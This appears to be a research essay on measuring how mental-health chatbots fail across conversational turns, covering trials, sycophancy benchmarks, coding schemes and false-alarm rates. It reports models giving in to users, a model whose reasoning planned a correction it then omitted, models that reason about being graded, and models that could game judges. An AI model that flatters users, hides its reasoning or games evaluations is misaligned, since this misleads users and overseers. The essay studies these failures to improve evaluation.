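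Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group (by 0.09 on a scale combining several questionnaires). At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so talking about a personal problem had no detectable lasting advantage over talking about a hobby. Every group had a chat, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only one short session, with people who were not seeking treatment.

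Luettgau and colleagues did analyse the transcripts, using language models to code them. People were more likely to follow advice after conversations that contained more of it relative to the conversation's length. An overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed advice, but in an exploratory analysis, flattery and a type of sycophancy the researchers call validation seeking did. These findings do not address whether people felt better.

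The trial also shows how a correlation can mislead. At follow-up, people who had followed the advice showed a greater improvement in well-being than people who had not (a difference of 0.11). This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the difference was at least as large in the control group (0.17), where any advice was about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be people whose lives are already improving, or who like to report good news to researchers.

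The researchers instructed the model to give actionable advice in some conversations and general advice in others, and well-being did not differ between the two conditions. However, the instruction to give actionable advice raised the density of advice by only 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.52 between the advice and hobby conversations. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether people would do better with a chatbot that gave much less advice.

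A small pilot trial in Afghanistan comes closer to connecting a model's way of talking with symptoms. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 women to ordinary GPT-4, a "supportive listener" version of it, or a waiting list. The supportive listener was instructed to be empathetic and non-judgemental, use simple language, and avoid pushy or repetitive questions. Anxiety and depression scores fell significantly in this group compared with the other two.

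Because the women were randomly assigned to the versions, this is some evidence that a model's manner can affect how people feel a week later. But the instructions changed many things at once, and the result needs repeating because each group had so few women.

Sahab and colleagues also measured language style matching, which is how similarly two parties use small words such as "I", "but" and "the". Women whose conversations showed more matching had larger falls in anxiety and depression. But matching was also higher with the supportive listener. That listener's instructions might have raised matching and separately reduced distress, which would produce the correlation even if matching had no effect. Checking for the correlation within each group would help, but the groups are too small to give a stable answer.

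Style matching is the only transcript measure linked to symptoms in these two trials, and the link is weak evidence of cause. Neither trial tested whether people fared better when the chatbot used their corrections, checked its paraphrases or resolved a rupture. Luettgau and colleagues counted users' objections only as part of an engagement score and did not examine how the model responded to them. Zhan and colleagues found that repetitive chatbots put users off returning, but this finding is about satisfaction rather than recovery. The case that failures across turns harm people who confide in chatbots therefore rests mainly on research on human therapy, where the cause of the correlations is also uncertain.

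### A trial that could connect turns with outcomes

Chatbots make it much easier to test the effect of a single behavior, because researchers can randomly assign people to two acceptable versions of a chatbot that differ only in that behavior.

Suppose people who look after a relative use one of two versions of a chatbot for six weeks. When a user objects to a suggestion, one version asks about the objection before suggesting anything else. The other responds as the model normally would, in messages of about the same length. Coders who don't know which version they are reading check that the two differ in this way and look for other differences. Several weeks later, the researchers measure sleep and distress, including among people who stopped using the chatbot, since it may have served them worst.

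The trial would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the versions. A difference of 0.1 is more realistic, given how small the effects in human therapy tend to be, and detecting it would take about 1,570 people per version. That is slightly more than the UK trial recruited. Adding a group without a chatbot would show whether either version helped at all.

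Researchers could also randomise within a conversation. Each time a user objected, the program would choose at random whether to ask about the objection or offer another suggestion, and the user's next few turns would show the immediate effect. Because the choice is random, what the user had said earlier could not explain the result, whereas it could in Chen and colleagues' data. This design can't measure lasting benefit, because every user receives a mixture of both replies, so the six-week trial would still be needed. The program would have to skip the random choice when a message suggested that someone was in danger.

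If users of the version that asks about objections did better over six weeks, the question might not be the reason, because a chatbot that stops to ask also gives less advice. A third version could acknowledge the objection and hold back further suggestions without asking anything. If its users did just as well, the benefit would probably come from giving less advice.

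## Turn-by-turn methods as alignment tests

Developers deciding whether to release a new model can't wait for a six-week trial with hundreds of people per version, so they rely on alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended in a set of situations. Such a test needs a clear definition of failure, a suitable sample of conversations and a judge who applies the definition reliably. It also needs a good reason for calling the behaviour a failure, and some protection against models that learn to pass without improving.

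Ignoring a correction comes closest to meeting these requirements of the failures that appear across turns. A coder can check from three turns whether the helper's reply still depends on the version the user has just corrected. The sample has to contain corrections, but researchers can find those in chat logs or write them into a simulated user's instructions. They don't need to know how often human therapists make the same mistake, because the user has just said what they meant. The test's weak point is that a model could game it by learning to repeat the correction back and then carry on as before.

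Asking too many questions is a poorer candidate for an alignment test. Coders can count questions fairly reliably, but nobody knows how many is too many. Alliance ruptures are hard to find, and codes for repairing or confronting a problem also tend to be unreliable. The psychologists who tested Baldo and colleagues' scheme reached agreement of only 0.329 on process alignment, which includes acknowledging a mistake, and 0.335 on challenging a client. A small difference between two models on either code would therefore mean very little.

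### Tests that already use several turns

Some alignment tests already follow a model through a conversation. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models for 14 behaviours that can make a model seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. A language model played a user who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. Each tested model had 960 five-turn conversations with this user, and a panel of three models labelled nearly all the behaviours.

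For nine of the 14 behaviours, the behaviour first appeared in the second reply or later in at least half of the conversations that contained it. A one-turn test would have missed those cases. But this doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. If a model showed a behaviour in 30% of its replies, regardless of what came before, the behaviour would first appear in the second reply or later in 64% of the five-turn conversations that contained it.

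The researchers' transition analysis is better evidence that human-like behaviour builds up over a conversation. Such behaviour was more common in replies that directly followed other human-like replies, although this may be because some topics invite it throughout.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked their codes against people's impressions, which few process-coding studies of chatbots have done. They had 1,101 people each talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to show many of the coded behaviours, and the other to show few. People rated the first version as more human-like (4.0 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale). This supports the codes as a set, but not each one separately, because the instructions changed many behaviours at once.

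Researchers have built more multi-turn tests for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses five-turn conversations in which the user's messages follow predefined persuasive strategies. It records how long a model keeps its position and how many times it switches.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a model that plays a mistaken user and responds to the tested model's latest reply, for up to 25 turns. On questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed, either by giving in to the user or by missing the error from the start, in 25% of cases after five turns and 65% after 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed in 51% and 97%. The simulated user may never concede, so these figures apply to conversations with an unusually stubborn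 person. Still, a five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures.

In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly told the user that traffic lights detect metal, not weight, and didn't give in until turn 12. In its written reasoning, it called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. A coder who read only the conversation might have concluded that the user had persuaded the model.

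Although these conversations are long, the judge receives only the latest exchange, so it can detect whether a reply asserts the false claim but not whether the reply uses a correction from six turns earlier. Each conversation also ends at the first recorded failure, so a single false alarm counts against the model. A human annotator checked 100 turns, half of which the judge had labelled as failures, and agreed with 88 of the labels. If all 12 disagreements were false alarms, about a quarter of the recorded failures would be wrong, though the real share is probably lower.

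A test of firmness alone would reward a model that tells the carer not to give their father a sleeping tablet but ignores the carer's exhaustion. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored sycophancy separately from whether a model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. A simulated user sent five messages in each of 500 scenarios, and another model judged each whole conversation. Eight models showed some sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios written to test it. Seven of the eight failed on acknowledgement in at most 5.5% of the scenarios written to test that.

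These rates don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use. The researchers wrote two scenarios for each combination of settings and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight they tested, so its score may look worse than it should. They report that 94% of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the first reply, but with five replies per conversation, 80% would come after the first if failures were equally likely at every reply. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to increase the pressure.

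The judge agreed well with human labels. On the validation conversations, its weighted kappa with people was 0.75 for sycophancy and 0.70 for acknowledgement, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 between people. On a separate set, which is a fairer check, it scored 0.63 and 0.66. One of the rules requires a model to change its view when the user supplies good evidence, which is close to using a correction. No model broke this rule in any of the 16 runs, so it can't be used to tell the models apart, either because current models are good at updating or because the scenarios made the evidence too obvious.

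*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil et al., 2025) brought something close to process coding into the judge. GPT-4o labeled each turn with its dialogue acts, meaning what the turn does, such as thanking, asking or giving feedback. Users' dialogue acts changed from one turn to the next about 73% of the time, so a judge that considers only the original request will often be out of date.

On one collection of conversations, GPT-4o's choice of final reply matched people's preference in 55.7% of cases when it was asked directly, 59.8% when it labelled dialogue acts first, and 64.1% with two further prompts. A choice counted only if GPT-4o repeated it with the order of the replies reversed, so guessing would have scored 25%. A specialised scoring model reached 68.7% without any dialogue-act labels. Ramnath and colleagues got their best results from juries, which combine the votes of several judges, but the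 juries still judged single replies.

Developers' published tests concentrate on danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to combine signs from several turns. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on these conversations than earlier models. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which a model checks replies for content that encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both tests can show that a reply stays within the company's policies, but a cautious refusal that psychologists read as a rejection, like the one in Iftikhar and colleagues' study, might still pass.

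Single-turn and multi-turn results can also differ. Anthropic reported that three of its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single requests involving clear risk, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed chatbots that teenagers use for mental health support and concluded that strong single-turn performance was hiding failures over several turns. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

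The instructions a company gives a model can also change the result. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem. Another company using the same models without those instructions might still have the problem.

Process coding could give each kind of test information about the user's side of the exchange.

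| Test | What it mainly measures | What process coding could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Human-like behaviour in replies | How users respond when a model claims to have feelings |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether a model gives up a correct position | Whether the user applied pressure, supplied evidence or corrected a misreading |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy and acknowledgement | Whether the advice changes after the model acknowledges a problem |
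| Ramnath and colleagues | Which final reply people preferred | What users wrote after receiving it |
| OpenAI's self-harm conversations | Whether replies are safe under its policies | When the model first asked about the danger, and whether the user then drew back |

### Whether human practice is the right standard

Codes describe what a model did, but researchers need a standard to call it a failure. Comparison with human helpers keeps them from treating everything a model does as a fault. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had five models answer clients' messages from counselling transcripts. Trained clinical reviewers coded the replies for signs that the model was doing the client's thinking for them, such as directive advice and ready-made solutions. The researchers call this pattern cognitive atrophy, although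 they measured the models' behaviour, not changes in how users think.

Over ten turns, all five models moved from open questions towards closed ones. This may be a fault, but human counsellors might also ask narrower questions as they learn about a problem or agree on what to do next. The main results include scores only for the models, so they don't show whether the counsellors' questions changed similarly.

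Trials also support human practice by showing that many people get better in therapy with a human therapist, but they tested whole treatments rather than individual habits. Probably some of a therapist's habits help, some make no difference and a few do harm. A model that copies average practice will copy all of them.

It is also unclear which humans a model should copy, because the transcripts that researchers use include poor sessions and training demonstrations. Even if a model used each kind of move as often as the best therapists do, that wouldn't establish that it was helping. A program that chose its moves at random, asking questions in 27% of its turns and giving advice in 4%, could match a clinician's proportions without reading what the client wrote. Baldo and colleagues, who brought models closer to clinicians' proportions by offering the models moves as tools, warn that a closer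 match doesn't certify competence or safety.

Differences between speech and writing are easier to deal with. Researchers can choose human helpers who type, as the counsellors at Li and colleagues' Chinese service do, and compare their messages with chatbot messages of similar length. A therapist's "mm-hm" would then not count as a turn the chatbot failed to produce.

A chatbot's role differs from a therapist's even when both type. When therapists tell a client that a story moved them, they are sharing a feeling. A chatbot that did this as often as the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study would look more like a therapist, but it would count as claiming feelings in Ibrahim and colleagues' test. Exploring a problem at length, as a therapist does, might also annoy people who only want a quick suggestion.

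Alignment tests can use clinical guidance as the standard instead of average practice. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 features of good care drawn from ten guidelines and manuals. These include not colluding with delusions, treating clients equally and hospitalising a client when necessary. A chatbot can follow the first two, but can't admit anyone to hospital. Guidance also includes little detail on timing. A coder can't tell from "show interest" whether a fifth question is one too many. Most of the manuals were for variants of cognitive behavioural therapy, so they may not represent other approaches.

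Moore and colleagues argue that a working alliance requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. If they are right, a chatbot could reproduce every turn of a good session and still lack part of what makes therapy work, and comparing transcripts would not show what was missing. They chose not to offer their experiments as a benchmark because they think a benchmark reduces therapy to a proxy. That is a good reason not to certify a chatbot as a therapist based on a score, but a weaker reason not to test for particular faults, since a chatbot that ignores corrections is doing something wrong whether or not it could form an alliance.

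The standard should therefore depend on the kind of failure. Clinical guidance is most useful for things a helper should never do, such as encouraging a delusion. For failures of listening, what the user says next is usually better evidence than the average rate among therapists. Human rates can show when something needs investigation, such as when a model gives more advice than any of 20 competent people typing to the same clients, but a higher rate alone doesn't make it a failure.

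### Simulated users and real logs

Simulated users make tests repeatable, but the results can depend on the simulator. Pulipaka and colleagues tried three simulators and found that sycophancy rates stayed about the same, but stronger simulators exposed more failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. A weak simulator could therefore make a model seem better at acknowledging feelings than it is.

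A simulated user can seem human and still be too easy to help. Crowdworkers gave Ibrahim and colleagues' simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the models it was talking to, but they were judging only the impression it made in a transcript.

Chat logs contain what real people wrote in response to a real chatbot, and they show where those people stopped replying. They also contain some of the most private things those people have written. The carer's messages describe their father's falls and their brother's failure to help, and neither man agreed to have strangers read about him. A neighbour might still recognise the family after the names are removed.

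Asking users for consent is necessary but affects the sample. People who had a humiliating conversation may be the least willing to share it, and those who agree beforehand may write more carefully. Someone in a crisis also can't easily consider a consent form. It might be better to ask the next day and let users clearly choose which conversations to share.

Developers hold most of the logs, so outsiders can rarely check the developers' results. OpenAI builds many of its tests from difficult production conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Academic teams often use the few public counselling datasets, as Badawi and colleagues did, or licensed transcripts that they can't share.

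Researchers can use logs of conversations from consenting users to learn how a failure happens and roughly how common it is. They can then create simulated users that reproduce the situation and test each new model with them. To check the simulation, they should use later logs to see whether the models that did better with simulated users also failed less often with real ones.

### What could happen if a model trained on the codes

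Pulipaka and colleagues advise against rewarding a model for scoring well on their judge, which developers may be tempted to do once they have a reliable code. The model would learn to match how the judge applies ten rules instead of becoming more honest and supportive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

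Their experiment with instructions shows that reducing one kind of failure can increase another. When they told Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its acknowledgement failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed that rise. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures less, to 24.9%, but did not increase acknowledgement failures. However, the researchers had tuned those instructions against their own scoring rules, so the improvement might not carry over to another test.

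Training on therapy codes could go wrong in similar ways. A model rewarded for formulations might begin every reply with "So what you're saying is" and then give the advice it would have given anyway. A model rewarded for avoiding ruptures might learn to be so agreeable that nobody complained, producing more of the polite compliance that detectors already miss. Even a reward based on the user's next turn, such as "yes, exactly," could teach the model to offer flattering paraphrases that people like to accept.

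Training on a code doesn't always have this effect. Zhan and colleagues reduced repetition by rewarding a model for varying its tactics, and its empathy rating didn't fall. They could tell only because they measured something they hadn't rewarded. Developers who train on some codes should keep other codes and a fresh set of conversations for testing. They should also have people read a sample of both the passes and the failures.

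Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI describes cases of a model reasoning about how it will be graded, and acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. Logs of real conversations help with this problem because the users in them are not pretending.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Failures across turns are often rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages contain a rupture. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 40 of those passages and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950.

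| | Rupture | No rupture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or about 30%. A chatbot that apologised at every flag would do so when there was no rupture in about seven cases out of ten. The detector is still useful to a human reviewer, who can find most of the ruptures by reading 135 passages instead of 1,000.

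Finding more of the ruptures would do little to make the flags more accurate, since even with perfect sensitivity only 34% of flags would be right. Raising specificity to 98% would cut the false alarms to 19, and 68% of flags would be right. Developers of a screening tool should therefore report how it performs on ordinary passages. A test set in which half the passages contain a rupture will make the flags look much more reliable than they would be in use.

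False alarms also hide differences between models. Suppose a new version of the chatbot causes only 20 ruptures per 1,000 passages. The same detector would find 16 of them and raise 98 false alarms, for a total of 114 flags. Flags would fall by only 16% even though ruptures had fallen by 60%. If the new version also wrote longer replies that triggered more false alarms, flags could increase.

The problem is far worse for rarer events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, the same detector would catch 80 of those 100 but also raise roughly 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. That is too many flags for any team of clinicians to sensibly read. Screening for such rare events needs a much more specific detector, or a requirement that a conversation show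 several signs before anyone reviews it.

### A staged procedure

Current evidence supports using these methods to find faults and compare versions of a chatbot, provided that people check the results. A reasonable procedure would have three stages, beginning with automatic screening. Researchers choose a few failures that they can define across turns, such as ignoring a correction or repeating a suggestion the user has rejected. A model then reads whole conversations, including the user's reactions, and flags the turns where each failure may have occurred. The flags are for choosing what people should read, so researchers shouldn't report the number of flags as the chatbot's failure rate.

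In the second stage, experts code a sample, which should include flagged passages and a random selection of unflagged ones to find what the detector misses. Two people code each passage independently, without knowing whether the detector flagged it or which model wrote the replies. Badawi and colleagues' human evaluation took 218 hours, including training and preparing the manual, so expert coding is practical for a sample but not for every conversation.

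Researchers can then use the experts' codes to correct the estimate. Suppose the experts read all 135 flagged passages from the example and confirm 40 ruptures. They also read 200 of the 865 unflagged passages and find two more. At that rate, there would be about nine ruptures among all the unflagged passages, so the estimated total is 49 in 1,000. If they had found one or four, the estimate would have been 44 or 57. Researchers should publish this range, since a difference of a few ruptures between two models could come entirely from which unflagged passages the experts read.

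The third stage is a close reading of the cases where the experts disagree with each other, and some where they disagree with the detector. One coder might call the carer's "Maybe. Thanks." a withdrawal, while another might think the carer has got what they needed and is going to bed. A conversation analyst would look at how the carer answered earlier suggestions and at anything they wrote later. If the carer comes back the next night and writes, "As I said, it's the stairs", the first coder was probably right.

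These readings can improve the manual, perhaps by adding a rule about thanks that follow a rejected suggestion. The coders should then test the new rule on fresh conversations, since it will fit the ones that inspired it. If the carer never comes back, the analyst may have no way to decide and should report the case as undecided.
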